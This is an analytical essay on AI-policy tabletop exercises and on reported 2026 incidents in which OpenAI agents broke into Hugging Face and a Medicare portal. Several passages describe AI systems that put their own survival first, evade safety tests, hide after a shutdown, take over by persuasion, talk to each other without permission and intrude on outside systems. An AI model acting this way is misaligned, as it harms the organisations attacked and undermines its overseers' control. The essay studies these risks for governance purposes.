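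The designers have since changed the cast. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game still typically had four teams in March 2025, but the companies were now firms like OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. With enough players, the organisers could add Google or another technology company. So start-ups, which previously had no role, now fill the main company roles, and the technology giant that was once always included is now optional.

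One player wrote a variant, *AGI development role playing game*, that adds a fifth group for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. These researchers have neither a government's authority nor a large technology company's computing power, so they resemble the actors that the designers had dropped. The variant deals with this by giving every group its own goals, resources and weaknesses.

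### Who played the 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, before most of these changes. In 38 of them, an existing group arranged to play together. The other five were at conferences, where the players did not know one another.

| Kind of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
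| Student groups | 6 |
| Conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |
| Total | 43 |

Courses and student groups account for 19 of the games. The table has no category for government departments, although officials may have played in the "other" games or at think tanks. The player pool therefore hardly overlaps with RAND's. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, one each in France and Singapore, and none in China. Eight were fully remote.

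Most sessions had eight to twelve players, in teams of two or three. The conference games were much larger, with 20 to 60 people.

At least 39 of the 43 games included players with some AI expertise. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in another 14, at least a couple of players were doing one or the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this expertise made the players' actions and stories more realistic. It probably did for the technical decisions, but someone who knows how to train a language model does not necessarily know how the Chinese leadership makes decisions, and the published record does not include the number of players who did.

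The organisers found most groups by word of mouth, so many players came from circles already interested in AI risk. All five conferences were effective altruism conferences. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

### Playing presidents and chief executives

The briefing slides include an instruction to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". Players found this easier for some characters than others. Avin and colleagues noticed early on that many players had at least some idea what a US president cares about and can do, but not what the head of a technology company or AI lab does. A good facilitator can explain the basics during the game, but it works better when players already know them.

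In the 43 later games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the mostly Western players were more comfortable in Western roles, but that confidence did not indicate accuracy. A player who hesitates over what the Chinese president would do has at least noticed the difficulty, but one who has followed American politics for years may play the US president fluently and still get the decisions wrong.

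A dice roll decides US presidential elections in Intelligence Rising, and because each turn covers two years, an election falls every second turn. If the other party wins, the same two or three people must play a new president with different priorities, which even American players struggled to do. Suppose a player has spent two turns negotiating a safety treaty as a Democrat, and the dice then elect a Republican who campaigned against it. She must then either abandon her own work or find reasons for the new president to keep it. The second choice is tempting, but it makes the simulated United States steadier than the real one.

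This is close to mirror-imaging, except that the player misjudges a leader of her own country. It suggests that organisers cannot assume the American team is accurate just because Americans are playing it. They could bring in new players after an election, including some who agree with the new president, though the newcomers would know less about the game so far.

The election rule is still valuable because it makes the other teams deal with something they cannot control. Axios quotes Gruetzemacher as saying that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". A Chinese team that makes a deal with one president has to consider whether the next will honour it. Players on a committee that meets for two hours on behalf of a single administration do not have to consider this.

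An organiser can learn much less from the game about how AI might affect an election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI became the deciding issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, and then only at the end. They take this as a sign that populations adapt slowly to rapid progress. But no team plays the voters, so the slowness comes from the rules and the facilitator's judgement.

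### A careful China and less careful companies

In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues remember, players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and companies as less careful than either. Company teams told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. Many put most of their resources into advancing as fast as possible, then rushed to add missing safety work just before deployment, preferably with government funding.

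Caution about AI safety did not keep the Chinese team from attacking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which two American companies raced each other, cut back on safety, and provoked the Chinese team into a military attack. A team may attack because it takes the danger of AI seriously or because it is losing the race. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place, Chinese or American, attacked to prevent the other from finishing first.

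No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though players often worried about AI and the rules make haste very dangerous. When several teams deploy radically transformative AI, each rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If team *i*'s system has probability *pᵢ* of being safe, and the rolls are independent, the probability that all the systems are safe is *p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*.

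Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful Chinese team has a 90 per cent chance of building a safe system and two hasty companies have a 60 per cent chance each. The chance that all three systems are safe is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32 per cent. If the Chinese players made their own system perfectly safe, this would rise only to 36 per cent. China's care would do little good unless China could also influence the companies, which is why the designers stress early agreements with strict verification.

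Such agreements were rare, and the facilitators found that parties often defected. In some games, the facilitator asked each party to a treaty to say in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity did not comply.

The game itself may partly explain the refusal to delay. Teams have victory conditions, and several often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. A company that holds its system back for two years to test it may never get another turn to deploy it. Real executives also face competitors and deadlines, but they expect the world to continue afterwards. An organiser could check this by not telling players which turn is the last, or by crediting teams that are still testing when the game ends.

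### Three explanations of the careful China

If the players were right about Beijing, this would be an important result, because an equally worried Chinese government could be a partner for Washington in the kind of crisis that RAND's players faced. Beijing might be worried about unsafe AI because a ruling party that wants to keep control of its country has little reason to welcome AI that nobody can control.

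The games offer some evidence that China would be as careful as players portrayed it. The pattern was strong enough for the facilitators to remember it after dozens of games with different groups, and the players understood the technology that would worry the Chinese government. But the groups came from overlapping circles, mostly in Britain and the United States. If they shared a mistaken view of the Chinese government, playing more games would only have repeated the mistake. The finding is also relative to the United States, so China may look careful because players understand its leaders well or because they expect little of the US government.

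The players' own fears are another possible explanation. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may assume that any sensible leader would agree. At an effective altruism conference, a team full of such people might play China cautiously without knowing anything about the country.

The players' own fears about AI cannot fully explain the Chinese team's caution, because the companies' players came from the same circles and behaved less carefully. They evidently could put their fears aside when a role called for it. Those fears may matter most where the role brief leaves a gap. Most people know that a company wants to beat its competitors, and can play that role without knowing much else about the company. If the Chinese team's players have no equally clear idea of the Chinese government's view of AI safety, they are more likely to fall back on their own. This would explain why the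 Chinese team was more careful than the companies, but by the same reasoning the US government should have been careful too, unless players believed that American politics would prevent it.

A third possibility is that the rules and the players' assumptions gave the Chinese government more control over its companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu effectively acted as one. The players on the two teams spent most turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies were much more likely to act without their government's knowledge, and often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation.

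The rules added to this difference. If the US team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra checks. One tested internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress. Another set the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a legal challenge. The facilitators treated complete nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West, which often gave China an advantage.

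Suppose each government wants its country's company to test its system for another two years. The Chinese players ask the Tencent players beside them, who agree. The American players have to bargain with Alphabet or try to take it over, and suppose they succeed half the time. Over many games, an observer would see China enforce caution every time and the United States only half the time, even though the two governments wanted the same thing.

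Chinese companies' obedience does not explain why the Chinese players wanted to be careful, because a government that controls its companies could just as easily order them to hurry. This explanation therefore works only in combination with one of the others. Either the players correctly judged that Beijing would be cautious, or they attributed their own caution to Beijing. In both cases, the obedient companies then carried out the cautious policy.

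The partnership also cuts the number of pairs that can bargain from six to three. If the American company also joins its government, as often happened late in the game, only one pair remains. The organisers have recruited four teams but are then watching a contest between two countries, with little chance to see a Chinese company resist the state.

China's position in the race may also matter. When neither government did much, American companies tended to get ahead. A team that is behind benefits from anything that slows the leader, including a strict safety treaty, so its players may argue for one even if they aren't worried about AI. If China is also behind in reality, a sound forecast would include this incentive and imply that Beijing's interest in caution will fade once China catches up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether the Chinese team became less careful in games where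 it led.

### Three facilitators' memories

The evidence for the careful China comes from Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. Their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems. When they write that some players portrayed Chinese or American leaders "more realistically", they are relying on their own judgement. They found that races in those games led to last-minute negotiations more often, which may reflect how real leaders would behave or what the facilitators expected of them.

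Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to make their recollections more systematic. After a game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing its main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from his own games as a reminder. The facilitators then wrote their answers to the research questions separately, which made it less likely that one person's opinion would dominate. Afterwards, Saeri led a session in which they grouped and discussed the answers.

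The forms covered only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the facilitators relied on memory and on client reports, which existed for about a quarter of all games. The three facilitators had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their accounts are not independent. They also ran some games differently, including how they handled nationalisation and how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, both of which affect how careful China appears.

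Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The biggest problem for the question of China is that they do not report the finding game by game. Readers cannot see how often the Chinese team was careful, who played it, whether Tencent obeyed or which facilitator was in charge. All three explanations predict a careful China, so a general impression that China was careful fits each equally well.

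An organiser would need to vary the casting and the rules deliberately to tell these explanations apart. They could recruit players who know equally little about China but differ in how much they worry about AI. If only the worried players made China cautious, the caution probably came from their own views. Past games allow a weak version of this comparison, since insurance companies played two and effective altruists played five, but two games are too few to support a conclusion. To test the effect of obedient companies, the organiser could apply the same checks to both governments and give Tencent a goal that conflicts with Beijing's. If the difference between the two countries then disappeared, the rules had probably caused it.

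Neither change would show whether the forecast is sound. To test that, the organiser would have to compare the forecast with something outside the game, such as the Chinese government's later decisions, or at least ask China specialists to judge an account of the game without knowing who had played.

The designers' aims may also have affected which games they remembered. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to run the game for members of the Trump administration, to help them realise that AI development needs some coordination or cooperation. That is a legitimate use of a teaching game, but a facilitator who hopes to convince people that cooperation is necessary may find a game in which China cooperated more memorable than one in which it ignored the danger.

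In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects research on how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their study. The tree may help government teams, whose players often struggled to think of effective regulation. It could also make Chinese teams' caution harder to interpret, because a team that chooses a safety measure from a prepared list may be following the designers' suggestion.

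More facilitators have joined since 2023, which should make the game less dependent on the original three. The designers have also surveyed players before and after each exercise, according to CSER, which promises publications "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani, who had helped develop the online version, and others, but it does not seem to have appeared as of October 2026. It would mainly measure how the game changes what players think, so it could not establish whether they portrayed China accurately. But if the surveys before play asked how worried each person was about AI, the designers could check whether the most worried players also portrayed China as the most cautious.

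## The AI Futures Project exercise: one player for each actor, including the AI

Intelligence Rising puts two or three people on each team, and nobody plays the AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, runs a tabletop exercise with about as many players but more actors. Most players have a role to themselves, and one of them plays the AI systems.

The exercise developed alongside AI Futures Project's best-known publication, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. The total later passed 30, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people.

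Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen a copy and is running it. The organisers start there because it is the last point they can forecast with much confidence. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, and the players decide whether to make them. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The scenario drew on the games and the games start from the scenario, so a game that ends the way the scenario does is not independent evidence for it.

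Each round lasts about half an hour and covers a few months. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* is a local session of the same game, organized by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, rolling dice if the outcome is truly uncertain.

### A varying cast

The organisers' public description doesn't list roles or advise on who should play them. Accounts of individual sessions show that the cast varies. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a dozen people, including the US President, the President's chief of staff and one man representing the entire AI safety ecosystem. The Montréal session had roles for the US government, a leading AI company's management, the same company's safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Another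 game, "Optimal China", included Europe and the safety community. A group in Munich offered roles including Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, the US National Security Agency and the *New York Times*.

Adler writes that each player in his session had been selected for a character and drew on experience in areas such as AI and national security. In Munich, players chose their own roles. This is friendlier and probably better for an evening among strangers, but it tends to give enthusiasts the roles they already have theories about.

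Two of these casts give one actor a second player. A chief of staff gives the President someone to argue with before deciding. If a company's safety team is played separately, its managers may have to overrule a person who has said aloud that the model is dangerous.

### A community in one chair

Someone who plays an actor alone can bargain quickly. If the President wants European support for a treaty, the European player can give it immediately, without holding a vote or consulting a government. This suits a game with half-hour rounds and lets the players try many more deals than real governments could in the months the game covers.

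The speed comes from leaving out people who might object. Real European governments would have to agree among themselves first, and some would want to protect a domestic AI company. A lone player can imagine those objections, but she has no reason to press them as hard as a minister who will lose votes over the deal.

How well one player can represent an actor depends on how the real actor makes decisions. One player is a fair stand-in for a president, who is also one person. A chief executive can also give orders, though the staff may refuse them or resign. No one can make decisions for the safety community, which consists of researchers, campaigners, charities and company employees who agree that advanced AI is dangerous but disagree about much else.

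Their disagreements showed in the replies to the AI Futures Project's second scenario, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. One respondent wanted to dissolve the AI companies and stop researchers from publishing discoveries, whereas Plan A would make the ideas behind new AI systems public. Another thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power might gain 15 to 30 years without much effort to slow progress in algorithms. A third wanted to use the extra time to make people more intelligent.

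A game with a single safety player tends to make expert advice look clearer than it would be, and perhaps more influential. The president in the game gets one answer when asking the safety community what to do, while a real president would hear conflicting answers and could pick the most convenient one or conclude that the experts didn't know.

Solo roles may also affect how the games end. In the podcast *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, discusses why so many of them finish with one person taking over the world. He makes a serious argument that if a few companies each run a million copies of their best model, whoever sets those models' goals has enormous power. But a coup is also easier when the head of the company is its only player. She doesn't need any engineer to go along with it, and the board can dismiss her only if the facilitator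 thinks of it. A few games with a second player inside the company who is free to refuse would help show how much of the pattern comes from the casting.

Giving an actor more players does not necessarily restore its internal disagreement. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame, a different AI game for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix. Three players formed a team called "The Public", which grumbled for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government. Because the three had to act as one, the public had a single opinion and then a single plan, much as it would have with one player. The essay proposes casting individuals instead, such as a labour leader, a human rights leader and an anti-AI leader, each with influence over part of the population. This would still take three players, but they could oppose each other.

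The Endgame also had an EU team at first, but Phoenix dropped it because its players found little to do. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw the same problem with minor actors in their early games. The AI Futures exercise has only one European player, so a role with little to do takes up fewer of the organiser's scarce seats than it would with a team of three.

### A player for the AI

RAND's Robot Insurgency fixed the rogue agents' behaviour before play began, whereas a live player can do things the organiser did not plan. In one AI Futures game, the AIs had goals that conflicted with human interests, and their player or players refused to build more powerful successors because they could not be sure of controlling them. In another, the American AI stopped improving AI systems until the company put people the AI trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's work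 in the meantime. Both moves surprised people, which is a good reason to have a player. However, one participant in the second game thought it unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

Giving the AI its own player also splits a job that is too large for one person. A facilitator who runs the AI decides both what it attempts and whether the attempt works. If she believes that superintelligence is unstoppable, both decisions will reflect that belief. A separate player has to come up with the AI's plan and explain it before she rules on it.

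Adler, who once worked at OpenAI, played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, because he and the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. The roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Using dice stops the player from choosing the kind of AI he expects or fears. It also lets the organisers run games in which the AI is harmless. In one such game, the Western AI shared human values, but the dice roll was secret, so the other players had to judge the AI by its behaviour. It kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities, and they took this as proof that it was dangerous. The AI's player explained afterwards that he had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

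Dice can set the AI's goals, but a person still has to make its plans, and Adler points out that his were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. The problem grows during the game because the AI becomes more capable every round and its player does not. In later rounds the facilitator has to compensate by letting mediocre plans succeed, so the AI wins because she assumed it would.

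The person playing the AI is also short of time. Thomas Kwa, who took part in "Optimal China", came away thinking that past a certain level of capability every important person will need AI advisers, and that an AI can use this position to take over by persuasion. In a group of twelve, the AI player has eleven people to advise and can give each less than three minutes if he divides a 30-minute round equally. A real system could talk to all eleven at once for as long as they liked. So the facilitator usually has to decide how persuasive the AI is as well. Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

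A commenter on the megagame essay suggests letting an online crowd play the AI together, because many people can do more thinking in a round than the human teams can. A crowd would help with the shortage of time but might find it harder to pursue one goal consistently. The Endgame had trouble even with an AI team of three, as some playtesters were unsure whether the team represented an independent superintelligence or criminals misusing a powerful model. A clearer brief would have fixed that, whatever the number of players.

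Someone like Adler suits the role because he knows how AI companies train and test their models. In "Optimal China", the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests failed to detect this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would never have committed. If the player had known nothing about such tests, they might have caught the AI, and the other players would have concluded that testing works. But people with this knowledge often took up the subject because it worried them, and they may play the AI as more cunning than it would be. Giving the role to a computer security specialist in some games and an AI safety researcher in others would show how much the outcome depends on who plays the AI.

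### Four factions or a million

One AI player can represent a single system or every AI in the world. In "Optimal China", the player sometimes had AIs with different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model before anyone uses it) come into conflict. The game used OpenAI's published rules for its models as a guide to what the AIs would obey. Principles such as human rights came first and the system prompt second. During a power struggle at an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

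A commenter on Kwa's account thought that having one to four AI factions still left out most of the variety. He expects future AIs to get most of their goals from their prompts and the software around them, as they do today, with training acting mainly as a limit. Two copies of the same model with different instructions would then be different actors, and there would be thousands or millions of such actors, all equally intelligent.

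One of the organisers replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt and worked towards the company's goals. They made up about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start of the game and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The other factions could cause trouble and issue warnings but had little power.

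The case for having one player represent many actors is stronger here than it could be for the safety community, because a million copies of an AI with the same instructions are much more alike than a million people. If the copies do act as one, a single player leaves out very little. The argument is weakest where it assumes that influence depends on computing power.

Suppose the five big factions have 90 units of computing power and everyone else has 10. Governments agree to a pause and switch off nine tenths of the big factions' machines, but cannot find everyone else's. The big factions now have 9 units and the others still have 10, so the AIs that the game left out control more than half of the remaining computing power. The game did include a phase in which the public could use the most advanced models. The public's AIs made little difference to the outcome, but might have mattered more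 after a pause.

Something like this happened in a game in Washington, also based on AI 2027, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by one of them, says that the AI went rogue so openly that governments agreed to unplug all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that it would probably outwit everyone, so they counted the game as lost. They didn't play out those last steps, and the verdict rests on what the players, who think about AI risk, already believed. Still, a game that ignored any AI with a small share of the hardware would have recorded a human victory.

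An organiser can therefore use one AI player while the largest systems dominate, and add a second when a copy escapes or a pause begins. A player whose country has already lost the war could take the new role.

### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

Kwa played in two versions of the exercise with different role briefs. In the first, similar to Plan A, the US government was far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

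Kwa attributes this to the two governments' different alternatives to a deal. If China rejects an American proposal, the United States will probably win the race, so China does well to accept almost any offer that leaves it a share of the future. The United States can reject a Chinese proposal and keep winning. In the game, China could not get support from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. China could impose strict safety rules on its own AI developers, but it would still have nothing to offer an American government that did not take the danger seriously.

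In an example with invented numbers, the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100. A deal makes AI safe and divides the 100 between the two countries. Without a deal, they race, and the winner takes everything. The United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A worried government also believes that a race carries a 40 per cent chance of AI taking over, which would leave both countries with nothing. Each government accepts a deal that gives it at least what it expects from racing.

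In "Plan A", the United States is worried and expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 from a race, so it can offer China up to 46. China is not worried and expects 10 from a race. In "Optimal China", the United States is not worried and expects 90, so it will offer at most 10, while China is worried and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

| Version | Least China accepts | Most the US offers |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan A" | 10 | 46 |
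| "Optimal China" | 6 | 10 |
| "Optimal China", with a 60 per cent US chance of winning | 24 | 40 |

A deal is still barely possible in the second row, but only if the United States keeps at least 90 of the 100. A Chinese player whose brief is to treat American dominance as unacceptable cannot sign it. China may have failed partly because of that second goal, not only because the wrong government was worried.

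Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult but thought its player could have been bolder. The game starts about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time, and he would like someone to try again and press harder for an early deal. The last row of the table gives a reason this might help. If China acts before the American lead grows so large, even an American government that sees no danger has a reason to give up more, because it might lose.

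### Rewriting one brief

Plan A depends on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. A game can help to show whether the plan would work if they took that action, but not whether they will take it, because the brief already says that the US government wants to. Changing the brief can show which parts of this assumption matter. If a game with a worried Chinese government ends the same way as one with a worried US government, campaigners could try to persuade either government. If it ends differently, they would need to persuade Washington.

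This works only if the organiser changes one thing at a time. Between Kwa's two games, the US government went back to its expected behaviour, the Chinese government became competent and worried, and China explicitly objected to American dominance. The players also changed. The AI's goals came from a random draw, so the AI in one game may have been more dangerous than in the other before anyone made a decision. Any of these differences could have changed who won.

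Chance alone could also explain the different results. If the briefs made no difference and humans won half of all games, two games would have different winners half the time, and a quarter of the time humans would win "Plan A" and lose "Optimal China", as Kwa saw. Luck would be a poor explanation if humans won all five games with one brief and lost all five with the other, since the chance of that pattern is 1 in 1,024 under the same assumptions. But ten four-hour games with twelve players take 480 player hours, about a third of what RAND's whole series had used after a year. An organiser with less time could at least fix the AI's goals in advance and give the same brief to two different people playing China.

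That second test would also address Kokotajlo's objection. A role brief can give a player worries but not competence, just as it could not make Adler superintelligent. If the person playing China misses a good opening, "Optimal China" becomes a game about an ordinary negotiator with unusual fears. The organisers could ask their strongest negotiator to play China, or let the player consult an adviser between rounds. A Western player might still misjudge what Beijing would offer, and a more confident performance would not fix that.

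## The AI incidents of 2026 compared with the games' lists of roles

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers without permission. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps.) The best-known target was Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another was the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody died and no governments came close to conflict, so both incidents were much milder than the crises in the games. But an organiser can use them to check whether a list of roles includes the people who find out first, those who need to know and those who can stop the agents.

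### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had removed the intruders, replaced the stolen login credentials and gone to the police. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model they were using.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, monitoring software flagged odd activity inside the company on 19 July. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July (OpenAI,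 2026).

Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, staff on call traced suspicious network activity to a test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The company repaired the damage and restarted its tests two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

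An organiser could start a game in the same way. One player runs the attacked company and knows a lot about the break-in, but not who did it. Another runs the developer and has a puzzling security alert. Neither has much reason to suspect the other, and the attacked company may blame a criminal gang or a foreign government. In Robot Insurgency the second briefing named the attacker, but here the players would have to work it out by comparing notes, and the organiser could see how long that takes.

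Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A useful decision for a player representing a rival AI developer could be whether to lift its restrictions for a company that claims to be under attack.

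Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and, five days later, ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

### Investigators, Congress and the courts

OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators were not paid, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

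OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the permitted period as 7 to 13 July. METR writes that the period began on 26 June, although almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the May warnings and OpenAI's handling of the incident were out of scope. The investigators could explain what the agents had done much better than who at OpenAI had known about it. They also admit that, while drafting the report, they worried a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

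A facilitator who simply announces what the investigators found leaves all of this out. A player in the investigators' role would have to bargain for access, and might accept a narrow investigation because the alternative is no investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for more, including that outsiders lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse training data. The investigator could make those demands in the game, and the developer's player would have to decide whether refusing looks worse than agreeing.

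Members of Congress were less patient. House members asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar complained about "hand-picked investigators". On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and a 1 October deadline, as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. He relied heavily on METR's findings but objected that the investigators could not question the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

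The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. It subpoenaed OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic in October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November and claims the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents but made only 27 public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested these allegations.

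The lawsuit came 18 weeks after the break-in began, so a role for Congress or a prosecutor is useful only if the game's turns give that player time to act. Robot Insurgency covers only about a week of crisis. Each turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, so the whole sequence would fit between one decision and the next. The AI Futures Project's rounds of a few months suit these roles best, because the developer could withhold logs from a committee in one round and face a lawsuit in the next.

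### The Medicare portal

An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages that a minister tabled in Parliament in November. The day counts are calculated from those dates and the date of the public announcement.

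| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, no later than 12 August | Up to 54 | Apparently nobody |
| From that record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to word reaching the Prime Minister's office on 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then Services Australia, the signals intelligence agency and one minister's office |
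| From then to the public announcement on 24 September | 5 | OpenAI, several ministers' offices and security agencies |

OpenAI caused most of the avoidable delay. It sent its email to an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there opened the email a day and a half later, spent the weekend and two working days confirming the weakness, and rated the incident "low" in impact. They took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told it.

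Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's slowness but also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce to review its procedures, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts. It had then written to technical staff instead of ministers because its people saw the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.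 Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Australia was a third country in this case, neither the developer's home country nor that country's main rival. It could close its own portal but could not inspect the model or order OpenAI to stop training it. It could also embarrass the company, call its executives to a hearing and threaten new laws, and this pressure seems to have had some effect. OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome compulsory reporting of such incidents, and that it had warned the state of New South Wales about a newer breach within 48 hours.

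A game needs at least two players to represent this, one for the agency that receives the warning and one for the minister who has to answer for it. If one person plays all of Australia, the Prime Minister knows about the email as soon as it arrives. The two players would also want different things. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent, so the victim also had reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while.

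### Who has a seat in the games

The next table compares the actors in the two incidents with the roles in the three AI exercises. "Played" means that a player makes the actor's decisions. "Facilitator" means that the facilitator makes them or the rules determine them during the game. "Absent" means that the actor's decisions are not part of the game, even if the written scenario mentions the actor. The AI Futures Project's column combines the casts of several sessions.

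| Actor | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Absent | Facilitator | Played |
| Developer's leaders | Absent | Played | Played |
| Developer's other employees | Absent | Facilitator | Played in some sessions, as a safety team |
| Attacked company or agency | Absent | Facilitator, unless a team is the target | Facilitator, unless a player is the target |
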